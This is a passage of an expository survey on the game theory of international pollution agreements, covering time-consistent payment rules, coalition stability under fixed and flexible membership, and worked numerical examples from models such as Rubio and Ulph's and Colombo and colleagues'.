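β(t) = r·φ(t + h) − [φ(t + h) − φ(t)]/h,

and as h shrinks to zero this becomes

β(t) = rφ(t) − dφ/dt.

φ is like a bank balance that earns interest at rate r. The player withdraws the interest, plus any extra needed to bring the balance down to its next promised level. If the promised level is due to rise, the player withdraws less than the interest.

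Game theorists call such a schedule an imputation distribution procedure. An imputation is a division of the total that gives each player at least what it could get alone. According to *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (Wu, Tur and Ye, 2025), Leon Petrosjan introduced the time consistency of cooperative solutions in 1977, and he and N. N. Danilov developed the payment schemes soon afterwards.

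Take r = 0.05 and a promise of φ(t) = 80 + 20e^(−0.1t), which starts at 100 and falls towards 80. The interest is 4 + e^(−0.1t), and the promise falls at the rate 2e^(−0.1t), so

β(t) = 4 + 3e^(−0.1t).

The present value of 4 a year forever is 4/0.05 = 80. The other part shrinks by 10 per cent a year on top of the 5 per cent discounting, so its present value is 3/0.15 = 20. The two add up to the promised 100.

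A constant payment of 5 a year is also worth 5/0.05 = 100 at the start. The table compares the two.

| Year | Promised value from then on | Payment under the rule | Value of the remaining constant payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 87.4 | 5.1 | 100 |
| 30 | 81.0 | 4.1 | 100 |

After ten years of constant payments, the player's remaining payments are still worth 100, but the agreed principle now gives it only 87.4. The total to be divided is fixed, so the other players together are 12.6 short. They would gain by renegotiating and applying the principle afresh, and if the shortfall leaves any of them with less than it could get outside the coalition, that player may leave. The player receiving constant payments would lose from a renegotiation, because 5 a year for ten years followed by a claim worth 87.4 is worth only 92.3 at the start.

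The payment β(t) covers everything a player receives, including the benefits and damage it gets directly. If a country's direct payoff at some moment is 9 a year and the rule gives it 7, it pays 2 a year to the others. The promises to all the players add up to the value of the grand coalition at every date, so the payments add up to the coalition's current payoff and the transfers sum to zero.

The rule works for any division whose value changes smoothly over time, but no timing of payments will keep a country in if the division gives it less than it could get by leaving. The rule also ensures time consistency only along the planned path. If the stock leaves that path, the players have to recalculate φ from the new level.

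*Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs* (Benchekroun and Taherkhani, 2013) uses the same division in a model where each unit of pollution does constant damage. A country's best level of emissions then does not depend on what the others do, so outsiders emit the same amount whether they respond to a group that forms, as the gamma assumption requires, or keep to the emissions they would choose with no coalition, as Petrosjan and Zaccour assume. In this case the Shapley value lies in the core. When damage per unit rises with the stock, the two treatments of outsiders are no longer equivalent.

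If one country protects itself against pollution, for instance by building levees, its Shapley share of the costs falls and every other country's share rises, even though the total cost falls. Benchekroun and Taherkhani conclude that dividing costs this way doesn't necessarily give all countries the right incentives to reduce the harm pollution does to them.

### When the remaining players stay together

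Wu and colleagues apply the payment rule without assuming that an exit ends all cooperation. Two of the three players in their game are farsighted and pay a tax that rises with the stock of pollution. The third is myopic and ignores the stock, so when acting alone it always emits as much as it can. Pollution breaks down naturally at a rate that switches from one season to the next, which is what "hybrid" in the title refers to.

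If one player leaves, the other two continue as a pair. The three can therefore agree on a division that keeps everyone in only if

value of the grand coalition ≥ sum of what each player would get by leaving alone,

and for time consistency this must hold at every date along the cooperative path. The players can then give each of them its exit payoff plus a share of whatever remains, and use the payment rule to deliver it. The payments rise and fall with the seasons. The myopic player accepts lower emissions because the other two compensate it.

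Maskin's example fails this condition, since 24 is less than 27. The pollution game satisfies it comfortably. If the rate of natural breakdown were constant, the model would satisfy it for any parameters that keep emissions between zero and their maximum. But the game has only three players, and Harstad's example satisfies the condition with three countries and fails it with four. The pollution game is therefore weak evidence that transfers could hold a large coalition together if the remaining members stayed together after an exit.

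### Would the others really stop cooperating?

For larger groups, much depends on whether the remaining members would really act singly after one leaves. If one of Harstad's ten countries leaves, each of the other nine gets 32 if they keep cooperating and 0 if they split up. So a country that expects the others to follow their own interests will leave. The minimum participation clause had the same weakness.

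Models also differ in how long cooperation breaks down after a deviation. In Petrosjan and Zaccour's model, as Grabisch and colleagues describe it, a deviation at any date makes all players switch to non-cooperative emissions for the rest of the game. In Germain and colleagues' model, cooperation resumes after one period. A shorter breakdown harms the remaining members less, but they would still do better during that period by cooperating among themselves.

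Chander replies that the remaining members may gain by splitting up if this brings the leaver back. In the game he uses to show this, each player announces in every period whether it will join. Those who are willing form a coalition, then either go ahead with it or dissolve it. If no coalition goes ahead, the players try again in the next period.

In Maskin's example, with the grand coalition's worth split according to the Shapley value, if player a refuses to join, b and c have two options. They can go ahead as a pair and share 14, or they can dissolve the pair and, if they expect a to join next time, share 8 + 8.5 = 16.5 one period later. Waiting is better if the discount factor δ is above 14/16.5, or about 0.85. Holding out would then only delay a's payoff, so a joins at once. In Chander's own pollution example, with three identical countries, each member of a pair gets 1/8 by going ahead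 and 1/3 in the grand coalition, so a discount factor above 3/8 is enough.

This answers the objection that splitting up is always against the remaining members' interests. If everyone expects the grand coalition to form in the next period, b and c do best by dissolving their pair, and the threat is subgame perfect. Chander concludes that smaller coalitions can be stable only if players are short-sighted or the rules restrict which coalitions can form, though he adds that very impatient players may also end up in one. He accepts that his repeated game has other equilibria, but expects the players to settle on the efficient one because each can work out that it gives everyone the highest payoff.

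The reply depends heavily on what happens when a pair goes ahead. In Chander's game, b and c collect their 14 and lose any chance of a larger agreement, but nine countries in a climate treaty can cut their emissions this year and still invite a tenth to join next year. If they dissolved the treaty in the meantime, they would lose a year of cooperation, so they would need some further reason to do it, such as a belief that going ahead would encourage the tenth country to stay out again.

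Later work builds credibility into the definition of the core. *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game* (Chander and Wooders, 2011) defines a gamma-core for games that unfold in stages, which narrows the ordinary core in the same way that subgame perfection narrows the set of equilibria. *Subgame-perfect cooperative agreements in a dynamic game of climate change* (Chander, 2017) applies a related idea to the climate. Chander also criticises the usual alternative, in which countries cooperate until someone deviates and then punish the deviation, because it may not leave every country better off than business as usual if the countries are too different from one another.

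Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis, whose work Grabisch and colleagues discuss, argue that a country thinking of leaving should work out which of the remaining members would want to leave next, and where the departures would stop. They consider it too optimistic to assume that the rest of the coalition would stay intact and too pessimistic to assume that it would collapse completely.

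## The same two-period game under both rules

When the talks reopen in Wagener and de Zeeuw's model, the countries have not expected it, so the results combine the effect of flexible membership with the effect of the countries' mistaken expectations. An earlier paper by Rubio and Ulph, *A simple dynamic model of international environmental agreements with a stock pollutant* (2002), compares the two rules without that complication. Its game has two periods, and every country knows from the start whether it can choose its membership again.

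The countries are identical, and in each period a country either pollutes, emitting one unit, or abates, emitting nothing. The order of moves depends on the rule:

- Fixed membership: each country decides whether to join. Members and outsiders choose their emissions for the first period and then, with the same members, for the second.
- Flexible membership: each country decides whether to join for the first period, and all choose their emissions. At the start of the second period they see the stock, decide again whether to join, and choose their emissions again.

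In this made-up example, there are ten countries, and abating costs a country 10. Each unit of pollution causes 3 in damage to every country in each period it is present. Pollution does not decay, and later payoffs are not discounted. A unit emitted in the first period therefore causes 6 in damage to each country, while a unit emitted in the second causes 3 because the game then ends.

### The second period under the flexible rule

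We solve the game backwards, starting with the second period. A coalition of three gains 9 in total from a unit of abatement, less than its cost of 10, so its members pollute. A coalition of four gains 12, so its members abate.

Four is also the stable size. Each of the four members gets 4·3 − 10 = 2. A member that leaves gets 0 because the other three stop abating, so none leaves. In a coalition of five, each member gets 5, but one that leaves gets 12 because the other four keep abating. In a coalition of fewer than four, nobody abates, so joining makes no difference unless it brings the coalition up to four. Rubio and Ulph assume that an indifferent country joins.

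All ten countries can therefore forecast that four of them will abate in the second period and get 2 each, while the other six get 12. They cannot forecast which four, and this matters in the first period if joining now affects a country's chance of being one of the four later.

### Who will be a member later

Under the random assignment rule, every country has the same chance of being a member in the second period, whatever it did in the first. In the example the chance is four in ten, so each country expects 0.4·2 + 0.6·12 = 8 from the second period and can decide whether to join in the first by considering only that period's payoffs. In the first period, a unit abated is worth 6 to each country, so two members are enough to make abatement worthwhile. Each gets 12 − 10 = 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. A third country would get 8 inside and 12 outside, so it stays out, and membership rises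 from two in the first period to four in the second.

(The future does not drop out so neatly if the harm per unit depends on the stock. A country that leaves then adds to the stock, which can change how many countries join next time.)

Under the status quo assignment rule, a country's present status strongly affects its later status. In the strictest version, present members keep their places and a lottery among the outsiders fills the rest. If two countries join in the first period, each gets 2 now and is certain to get 2 later, for a total of 4. If one of them leaves, nobody abates in the first period and it gets 0. In the second period, nine outsiders draw lots for three places, so it has a one-in-three chance of being a member and expects about 8.7. This is more than 4, so it leaves. The country that remains would also do better by leaving, so nobody joins in the first period.

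A milder version can have the same effect. Joining raises a country's payoff by 2 in the first period, and being a member instead of an outsider lowers it by 10 in the second. So a country joins now only if that raises its chance of being a member later by no more than 20 percentage points.

In one version of their flexible model, Rubio and Ulph likewise find that no country joins in the first period and some join in the second. This result offered a reason for the delay that Karp and Sacheti (1997) had assumed in one of their cases. Rubio and Ulph think it is more realistic for a country's current membership status to matter, but they use random assignment with an infinite horizon because the status quo rule is much harder to analyse there.

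### Choosing once

Under fixed membership, four members would be enough for the coalition to abate in both periods. Each would get 14 in the first period and 2 in the second, or 16 in total. But if one stays out, the other three still abate in the first period, because 3·6 is more than 10. The outsider gets 18 in the first period and nothing in the second, so it prefers to stay out. The only stable coalition has two members, who abate in the first period and pollute in the second.

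If the harm is 4.5 per period instead of 3, two members are still enough in the first period, and three are enough in the second. Under fixed membership, a third country gets 20.5 by joining and 18 by staying out, so it joins and abates in both periods. Under flexible membership with random assignment, it stays out in the first period because it loses nothing in the second by doing so.

The table shows how many countries abate in each period, followed by the total gain to all ten countries compared with nobody abating.

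| Harm per unit per period | Fixed | Flexible, random assignment | Flexible, status quo assignment | All ten abate in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5, then 0: gain 55 | 5, then 10: gain 60 | 5, then 10: gain 60 | 115 |
| 3 | 2, then 0: gain 100 | 2, then 4: gain 180 | 0, then 4: gain 80 | 700 |
| 4.5 | 3, then 3: gain 345 | 2, then 3: gain 265 | 2 or 0, then 3: gain 265 or 105 | 1,150 |

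With random assignment, the flexible rule does better in this example for any harm from 1 up to 4, and the fixed rule does better between 4 and 5. Rubio and Ulph similarly find that membership rises over time under the flexible rule, and that global welfare is higher than under the fixed rule for a wide range of parameter values. The ranking can also depend on the assignment rule. In the middle row, where present members keep their places, flexible membership produces less than fixed membership.

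In the first row, the grand coalition forms only in the second period. Abating is worthwhile only if all ten countries join, so each is indispensable. For the same reason, full cooperation in that period gains them little, adding only 5 to the total. *Stable International Environmental Agreements with a Stock Pollutant, Uncertainty and Learning* (Ulph, 2004) uses a related two-period model and also finds that the stable size can be anything from two countries to all of them, depending on the parameters.

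### Learning how harmful pollution is

Countries may also learn more about the harm between decisions, which seems a reason to let them reconsider. Suppose the harm per period is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5, so it still averages 3. If the countries never learn which it is, four join in the second period, as before. If they learn before the second period, seven join when the harm is low and three when it is high.

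Average second-period membership therefore rises from four to five, but the expected gain from that period falls from 80 to 70, because the large coalition forms when abatement is worth little and the small one when it is worth a lot. Ulph (2002), *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning*, finds more generally that under the flexible rule, learning raises future membership but lowers global welfare. Under the fixed rule, learning lowers neither membership nor welfare unless expected damage and uncertainty are both high.

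Learning nevertheless strengthens the case for flexible membership over fixed. Ulph shows that the fixed rule gives higher welfare if at least as many members abate as under the flexible rule, in each period and whatever the damage turns out to be. That happens for 20 per cent of parameter values without learning and 2 per cent with it. The example suggests why the condition is so hard to meet. A fixed coalition would need seven members to match the flexible one when the harm is low, but each of the seven would gain 6.5 on average by staying out. (The percentages count combinations of parameters in the model, and some combinations may be much more realistic than others.)

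In the example, the prospect of learning doesn't affect how many countries join in the first period, because the expected harm from a unit emitted then is 6 either way. The example assumes that each unit does the same harm whatever the stock. Ulph drops that assumption in *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning* and still finds that future learning has almost no effect on current membership under the flexible rule.

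### What the last period does to the result

Membership rises in the example because a unit emitted in the second period does half as much harm as one emitted in the first, so it takes more members to make abatement worthwhile. The later unit does less harm only because the game ends sooner after it is emitted. Rubio and Ulph describe the same problem in their own model. Even when they let the harm per unit rise with the stock, the shorter horizon made late emissions less damaging. They say this drove the rise in membership, and they call it an undesirable characteristic of the two-period model.

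We can test how much the early end of the game matters by letting second-period emissions do harm for one more period after the last decision. With a harm of 3 per period, a unit emitted in either period then does 6 of harm to each country. Two members are enough in both periods, and the fixed rule and the flexible rule with random assignment give the same result, a gain of 200. Under the status quo rule, still nobody joins in the first period, and the gain is 100. So the early end of the game explains the advantage of flexible membership in the middle row of the table, but not the reluctance to join early when existing members keep their places.

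If pollution instead becomes more harmful over time, the ranking of the two rules can reverse. In the earlier two-period example, three countries abate in both periods under the fixed rule, but only two abate in the second period under the flexible rule with random assignment. In Rubio and Ulph's infinite-horizon model, membership also falls as pollution builds up, and they leave open whether flexible membership would still give higher welfare than fixed membership.

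### When pollution can make the damage jump

Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2015), in *International Environmental Agreements under Endogenous Uncertainty*, compare the two membership rules in a two-period model where the damage from pollution may suddenly shift to a higher level. The uncertainty is endogenous, meaning that the countries affect it themselves. The larger the stock of pollution in the first period, the more likely the shift.

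They find that full cooperation can be sustained only when the probability depends on the stock. If the shift is large enough, this can resolve what they call the "puzzle of small coalitions".

The ten-country example helps to show why the source of the risk matters. With a harm of 3 per period, a country that pollutes in the first period saves 10 and suffers 6 from its own unit, so it gains 4. Suppose that each unit also raises the chance of a shift by 2 percentage points, and that a shift would cost every country 200. The extra risk costs the polluter another 4, which wipes out its gain. If the chance of a shift were 20 per cent whatever anyone emitted, a country could do nothing about it and would still gain 4 by polluting. (This is an extreme case, because a country facing the extra risk would be willing to abate even without a treaty.)

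The membership rule also affects when countries abate. With endogenous uncertainty, Nkuiya and colleagues find that the stock is lower in the first period under flexible membership than under fixed membership, and higher in the second. In the ten-country example with a harm of 3 and random assignment, by contrast, countries did the additional abatement under the flexible rule in the second period. The results probably differ because countries have most to gain from cooperating while they can still reduce the risk. By the second period the shift has either happened or not, and under the flexible rule members can leave.

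Here too, late emissions look less harmful than they would in a longer game. Only the first-period stock affects the chance of a shift, so second-period pollution cannot cause one later. If the risk continued, countries would still have a reason to limit the stock in the second period, and cooperation under the flexible rule might not weaken as much. Even within two periods, the lower early stock is not enough to tell which rule is better for the countries, because they must weigh a smaller chance of a shift against more pollution afterwards.

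## Choosing again every period, without end

In the two-period games, a unit of pollution emitted late did less harm only because the game was about to end. Rubio and Ulph removed the ending in their 2007 infinite-horizon model. Countries decide at the start of every period whether to belong to the coalition, and they know from the outset that they will keep making this decision.

As in the two-period game, N identical countries choose in each period whether to pollute or abate. A country that pollutes emits one unit and gains a benefit of 1. A share ρ of the pollution stock carries over to the next period. A stock of z causes each country damage of λz + μz², where λ and μ are positive constants, so each extra unit does more harm than the last. Damage in each period depends on the stock at the start of that period, so a unit emitted today first does harm in the next period.

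There is no last period to work backward from, so Rubio and Ulph use a value function, W(z). This is the present value a country expects at the start of a period with stock z, before it knows whether it will be a member. A lottery again picks the members each period, so W is the same for every country.

W(z) already includes the effects of future membership, so a country considering whether to emit one more unit takes into account both the extra damage and the effect of a higher stock on how many countries will join later.

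### The smallest coalition that abates

Suppose a country stays outside the coalition, and let x be next period's stock if it abates. Polluting earns it 1 now but raises next period's stock to x + 1, which lowers its discounted future payoff by δ[W(x) − W(x + 1)]. Rubio and Ulph choose λ and μ so that this loss is always below 1, which means outsiders always pollute.

Members add up the cost to all of them. If all n members abate and the N − n outsiders pollute, the next stock is ρz + N − n. The members prefer this to letting one of their number pollute if

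n·δ·[W(ρz + N − n) − W(ρz + N − n + 1)] ≥ 1.

Let m(z) be the smallest whole number n that satisfies this condition. The coalition abates if it has at least m(z) members and otherwise pollutes like everyone else.

### Why exactly m(z) countries join

The proof that m(z) is the only stable size compares what a country gains and loses by changing its status.

In a coalition larger than m(z), one departure leaves at least m(z) members, and they continue to abate. A member that leaves gains 1 and adds one unit to the stock, which reduces its payoff by less than 1, so members prefer to leave. For the same reason, no outsider wants to join a coalition that already has m(z) members.

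In a coalition of exactly m(z), one departure leaves too few members to make abatement worthwhile, so they all pollute. The leaver still earns 1, but next period's stock is now higher by m(z) units instead of one. Writing m for m(z), it stays if

δ·[W(ρz + N − m) − W(ρz + N)] ≥ 1.

The expression on the left is the cost to one country of m extra units. Each unit costs the country at least as much as the one before it, so together they cost at least m times as much as the first. By the definition of m(z), m times the cost of the first unit is at least 1, so the condition holds and the member stays.

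If a coalition has fewer than m(z) members, nobody abates. A country that joins changes nothing unless it brings membership up to m(z), in which case it gains by joining. Indifferent countries again join, so membership rises to m(z).

Because the lottery ignores past membership, the only lasting trace of an exit is a larger stock.

Knowing m(z), one can write down the equation that W must satisfy:

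W(z) = 1 − m(z)/N − λz − μz² + δ·W(ρz + N − m(z)).

A country is a member with probability m(z)/N, and members give up the benefit of 1. The remaining terms are the damage from today's stock and the discounted value of starting from tomorrow's stock.

### Fourteen members, then nine

Rubio and Ulph solve the model numerically for 50 countries, with δ = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and a starting stock of 50. They treat a period as about five years. They approximate the value function by W(z) = A − Bz − Cz², and in one case B = 0.064 and C = 0.000082.

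With this function, one more unit on top of a stock of x costs a country about B + 2Cx. (This uses the derivative of W in place of the difference W(x) − W(x + 1). The exact difference is larger by C, which is too small to matter here.) Members therefore abate if

n ≥ 1 / (δ·[B + 2C(ρz + N − n)]).

Since n appears on both sides, finding it takes trial and error. At the starting stock of 50, the right-hand side is about 13.6 for both n = 13 and n = 14. This means 13 members are too few but 14 are enough, so the coalition has 14 members.

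If one of the 14 members leaves, all 50 countries pollute, and the next stock is 95 instead of 81. The leaver earns 1 but loses about 1.04. If there were 15 members, a country that left would earn 1 and lose only about 0.07.

As the stock grows, each unit does more harm to each country, so it takes fewer countries for the combined harm to reach 1. Under the rule, the coalition has 14 members in the first period, 13 in the next two, then 12, 11 and 10, and nine from the fifteenth period on. The other 41 countries pollute, and the stock approaches 410, where natural decay removes the 41 units they emit. At that stock the right-hand side of the condition is about 8.02, so eight members are just too few and nine remain.

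If pollution starts very high, membership moves the other way. At a stock of 750, six countries are enough. As natural decay reduces the stock, a seventh joins at about 706 and an eighth at about 537. The stock then settles at 420, and the ninth never joins because eight members are just enough at that level. Rubio and Ulph also found final memberships of both eight and nine in this case, depending on how they calculated them. They attribute the difference to countries coming in whole numbers, but 8.02 is so close to 8 that their approximations could also explain it.

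Once the stock settles, the coalition stays the same size, but its members keep changing. With nine places and 50 countries, each country has an 18 per cent chance of being a member in any period.

The rule gives a stable coalition size for every stock, including those that nobody expected to reach, so membership is subgame perfect. For example, if an accident pushed the stock from 410 to 600, the coalition would shrink to seven members and then rebuild to eight.

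### Large coalitions when little is at stake

Rubio and Ulph solved nine cases with different levels of damage. The table shows five of them, with gains measured per country relative to no cooperation.

| Gain if all 50 always abate | Members at the start | Members in the end | Final stock | Gain achieved | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 41 | 38 | 120 | 6.9 | 92% |
| 46.1 | 14 | 9 | 410 | 16.1 | 35% |
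| 84.7 | 9 | 5 | 450 | 18.2 | 21% |
| 140.5 | 7 | 5 | 450 | 19.4 | 14% |
| 265.7 | 4 | 3 | 470 | 21.2 | 8% |

Without cooperation, the stock settles at 500. When damage is high, the coalition barely lowers it.

The gain achieved hardly changes in the lower rows, even though the possible gain keeps growing. This is because m(z) makes the coalition only just large enough for abatement to be worthwhile, so its members' combined abatement is worth little more than 1 to each country. In the first period of the worked case, it is worth about 1.04. An outsider keeps all of that, while a member gives up 1 to abate and is left with 0.04. When δ is 0.95, a gain of 1 in every period forever has a present value of 20, which is roughly where the figures level off.

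Barrett found in a one-period model that problems with greater damage support smaller coalitions. In Rubio and Ulph's model, the coalition for a single problem also shrinks as pollution builds up. They also point out that membership changes most where there is least to gain from cooperation. When the possible gain is 266, the number of members falls only from four to three.

These cases also come from the favourable end of the range. Rubio and Ulph chose low levels of damage because higher ones left little variation to study. Over most of the range they allow, the coalition has two or three members throughout and achieves less than 5 per cent of the possible gain.

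The grand coalition doesn't form in any of the nine cases. For all 50 countries to stay, abatement would have to be worthwhile for 50 members but not for 49, so that any country's departure would end it. Even in the mildest case, 41 members are enough to make abatement worthwhile at the start, so the other nine can stay out and the rest will still abate.

### How far to trust the numbers

Rubio and Ulph make three approximations to find A, B and C. They let the number of members be a fraction, replace the resulting formula for membership with a quadratic, and drop all terms in z of higher order than z². They start from the value function for a world without cooperation, work out membership from it, use that membership to calculate a new value function, and repeat until the coefficients stop changing.

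As a check, they simulated the model with whole numbers of countries. The final membership agreed with the approximation in eight of the nine cases, and the final stocks were within 2 per cent of each other. The simulations do not test the value function, because they use the same coefficients.

In the worked case, the quadratic gives a country an expected payoff of about −35.0 at the starting stock. Adding up the country's average payoffs along the simulated path gives about −31.4, close to the −31.3 that Rubio and Ulph report. Membership depends only on how steeply W falls, so an error in W's level alone does not affect it, but an error this large suggests that the slope may also be inexact.

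The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that members all act alike, so that if one leaves a coalition of m(z), the rest all pollute. But the first units of pollution a coalition prevents are the most harmful, so preventing a few may be worthwhile even when preventing them all isn't. In the third period of the worked case, the stock is about 110 and the stable size is 13. If one member left, the remaining 12 would do best, by the rounded coefficients, to have four abate and eight pollute. The member that left would earn 1 and lose only about 0.74, so it would leave. The exact sizes in the table therefore depend partly on the assumption that members act alike.

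Several other assumptions limit what the model can establish:

- Outsiders already emit as much as they can. Grabisch and colleagues draw attention to this cap. Without it, outsiders might respond to the coalition's cuts by emitting more.
- The lottery for membership takes no account of the past. Rubio and Ulph call this "clearly unsatisfactory", and the status quo rule had given quite different results in the two-period game.
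- Members keep their promises. As in Harstad's one-period game, cheating would pay better than leaving. In the first period of the worked case, a member that secretly polluted while the other 13 abated would earn 1 and lose only 0.07, and the model has no later punishment for it.

### Shrinking coalitions in a calibrated climate model

A recent model with more realistic countries also has a coalition that shrinks as conditions get worse. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) divide the world into 12 regions and fit each region's benefits and damage to economic and climate projections. Members share their joint payoff by a rule based on the Shapley value, and technology sharing and easier trade slightly raise their production.

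In the main simulation, all 12 regions start in the coalition. India leaves around 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and an abrupt, damaging change in the climate becomes possible. That change happens in 2060 in the simulation, and a group of other Asian countries leaves afterward. The United States, the European Union, Japan and other rich countries stay throughout.

The reason differs from the one in Rubio and Ulph's model, where fewer members are needed as the harm per unit rises. In the model of Cai and colleagues, the gap between members' and outsiders' emissions cuts widens as the temperature rises, so membership becomes more demanding. Cai and colleagues prove this for identical regions and find numerically that coalitions are smaller when the gap is wider.

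Cai and colleagues recalculate the stable coalition at each temperature, but their value functions treat every coalition as permanent. Unlike Rubio and Ulph's, their regions therefore do not anticipate changes in membership. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they compare stable coalitions at different temperatures and do not derive a path of countries joining and leaving.

### Members who only partly count each other's interests

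By contrast, in Colombo and colleagues' 2022 model, a coalition can start small and grow until it contains everyone.

The n countries in this model build up a stock of something they all value, such as measures that limit climate change. Each unit gives every country a benefit of 1 per year until the game ends at date T. A country can contribute up to one unit a year, at a cost of c, and can join or leave the coalition at any instant. At time t, a new unit is worth

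a(t) = (1 − e^(−r(T − t)))/r

to each country, where r is the discount rate. This is always less than c, so no country contributes alone.

The main difference from other models is how members choose their contributions. Each member maximises its own payoff plus a fraction α of the other members' payoffs, rather than the members' joint payoff. Colombo and colleagues call α the coefficient of cooperation, where 1 means full cooperation and 0 means none. They compare the Kyoto Protocol to an agreement with a high α and the Paris Agreement, which lets countries set their own targets, to one with a low α. The coefficient affects only what members must contribute. A country considers only its own payoff when it decides whether to join.

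A coalition of m countries contributes if

[1 + α(m − 1)]·a(t) ≥ c,

so the smallest coalition that contributes has

m = 1 + (1/α)·[c/a(t) − 1]

members, rounded up to a whole number.

As in Rubio and Ulph's model, the stable coalition is the smallest one that acts. A member that leaves a larger coalition saves c and loses only its own contribution, which is worth a(t) to it. If a member leaves the smallest one, all contributions stop, so it saves c but loses m·a(t), which is at least c.

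A lower α makes the coalition larger. If members give little weight to each other's benefits, more of them are needed before contributing seems worthwhile, and each is still indispensable. The coalition also grows over time. Later contributions have fewer years in which to bring benefits, so a(t) falls and more members are needed.

Colombo and colleagues give an example with 120 countries, a discount rate of 10 per cent, a cost of 12 and a game lasting ten years. Their formula gives the following numbers of members.

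| Year | Members if α = 0.8 | Members if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 30 |
| 9 | 16 | 60 |
| 9.5 | 31 | 120 |
| 9.7 | 51 | agreement has ended |

With α = 0.2, all 120 countries are members by year 9.5, but the agreement ends almost at once. Soon afterwards, even 120 members would give each other's benefits too little weight to keep contributing. With α = 0.8, the agreement lasts until year 9.87. Full cooperation by every country would continue until about year 9.90.

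Colombo and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between an agreement's depth, duration and breadth. A high α makes the agreement deeper and longer-lasting than a low α does, but with fewer members. They prove that global welfare is higher under the low α for as long as the agreement exists. After it ends, either α can give higher welfare.

"Shallow" has an unusual meaning here, however. Benefits and costs are proportional to contributions, so a member contributes either nothing or the full unit. Each member of the six-country coalition with α = 0.2 contributes as much as each member of the three-country coalition with α = 0.8, which helps to explain why the larger, looser coalition does better. In a model where a lower α also reduced each member's effort, this advantage would be smaller and could disappear.

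The stability of the tighter agreement also depends on what members assume about future membership. In the comparison above, a country can reconsider at each instant. Colombo and colleagues instead calculate payoffs as if the current membership will last until the end. By their formulas, a member of the four-country coalition in year 5 would gain about 36 from everyone's contributions and lose about 47 by making its own, so it would rather leave.

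### Growth that depends on the ending

Membership grows in this model because the game is nearing its end, as in the two-period games. When Colombo and colleagues let the game continue forever, a new unit is always worth 1/r to each country, and membership is constant. In the example, 1/r is 10, and the coalition has two members whether α is 0.8 or 0.2.

This also explains why their result is the opposite of Rubio and Ulph's. In both models, the stable coalition is the smallest one for which acting is worthwhile. Fewer members are needed as rising damage makes action more valuable, while more are needed as a shortening horizon makes it less valuable.

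Colombo and colleagues support their prediction with the records of six treaties, all of which gained members over time. The number of countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol rose from 5 to 101 in five years and eventually to 192. This is weak evidence for their mechanism. Ratification takes time in any case, and most of these treaties have no final date, so no approaching deadline could make new members more necessary. Ratification also doesn't show that a country is contributing, which is what membership means in both models.

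### A permanent coalition of everyone

With an infinite horizon, the grand coalition can form at the start and last forever if α is low enough. The required value is the lowest at which all n countries together would still contribute:

α = (cr − 1)/(n − 1).

In the example this is about 0.00168. All 120 countries join, each contributes its full unit, and the outcome is as good for the world as full cooperation. No country leaves, because if one did, all contributions would stop.

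If one country left, the others would seem to have little reason to stop. The remaining 119 would each pay 12 a year and receive contributions worth 1,190, and to continue they would only have to raise the coefficient from about 0.00168 to 0.00170. A country that expected them to do this would leave, since it would save 12 and lose only 10. Like a minimum participation clause that requires every signature, the low coefficient deters countries from leaving only if the members can't change the terms.

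Colombo and colleagues take the coefficient as given, but note that if the countries chose it themselves, it would have to remain their best choice at every later date. By contrast, the 13 countries left behind in Rubio and Ulph's first period stop abating because it would cost them more as a group than they would gain, so they have no reason to amend the treaty and carry on.

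## Varying how long countries are bound

Countries under fixed membership choose once whether to join, while those in Rubio and Ulph's infinite-horizon model choose again about every five years. A treaty could use any length in between. Supanut (2011) mentions in *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement* that the Kyoto Protocol's first targets covered the five years from 2008 to 2012. Nkuiya lets the length of the commitment, h, take any positive value and studies how the number of countries that join changes with it.

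At the start of each period of length h, countries decide whether to be members. Each then chooses a constant rate of emissions for the whole period. If h is infinite, they make these choices only once.

### One period of length h

There are N identical countries. A country that emits at rate q, which must lie between 0 and 1, earns a·q per unit of time, and a stock of z costs it γz²/2. The symbol ρ now stands for the rate at which the stock decays, and no longer for the share that remains. If the countries emit Q in total, the stock at the end of the period is

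z′ = z·e^(−ρh) + Q·(1 − e^(−ρh))/ρ.

The first term is what remains of the old stock, and the second is what remains of the emissions added during the period. With ρ = 0.005 and Q = 20, for example, a stock of 900 grows to about 1,051 in ten units of time.

Let F = (1 − e^(−rh))/r, the present value of earning 1 per unit of time until the period ends. Let D(Q, z) be the present value of the damage one country suffers during the period. As in Rubio and Ulph's model, a lottery picks the members each time, and W(z) is what a country expects before the draw. An outsider's Bellman equation is then

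O(m, z) = max over q of [ a·q·F − D(Q, z) + e^(−rh)·W(z′) ].

The m members choose their emissions together. If S is the sum of those emissions, their equation is

m·M(m, z) = max over S of [ a·S·F − m·D(Q, z) + m·e^(−rh)·W(z′) ].

At the start of each period, Nkuiya applies the internal and external stability tests to these two values and selects the largest coalition size that passes both. As h grows, e^(−rh) approaches zero and W drops out of both equations, leaving a single membership decision that covers the whole future.

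### Ten members or seven

Nkuiya simulates 20 countries with a = 367, a discount rate of r = 0.025, γ = 0.001, ρ = 0.005 and an initial stock of 900. He doesn't name the unit of time, but the discount rate suggests years. Ten countries join at the start if the commitment lasts four years or less. The number falls as the commitment gets longer, reaches seven at about 61.2 years, and stays there for all longer commitments, including an infinite one.

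One can check the infinite case by hand. Emitting one unit a year forever is worth 367/0.025 = 14,680 to a country. When all 20 countries emit at the maximum, one more unit a year lowers each country's payoff by about 2,381 in present value. Six members together would save 14,286 by cutting that unit, which is less than the 14,680 it is worth to the country emitting it. Seven would save 16,667, so they cut. The table gives the payoffs relative to having no coalition.

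| Members | Cut by each member | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 529 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1,956 | 8,340 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,663 | 15,105 |
| 20 | 1 | 17,701 | 31,486 |

As in Rubio and Ulph's model, the stable coalition is the smallest one that acts, which here has seven members.

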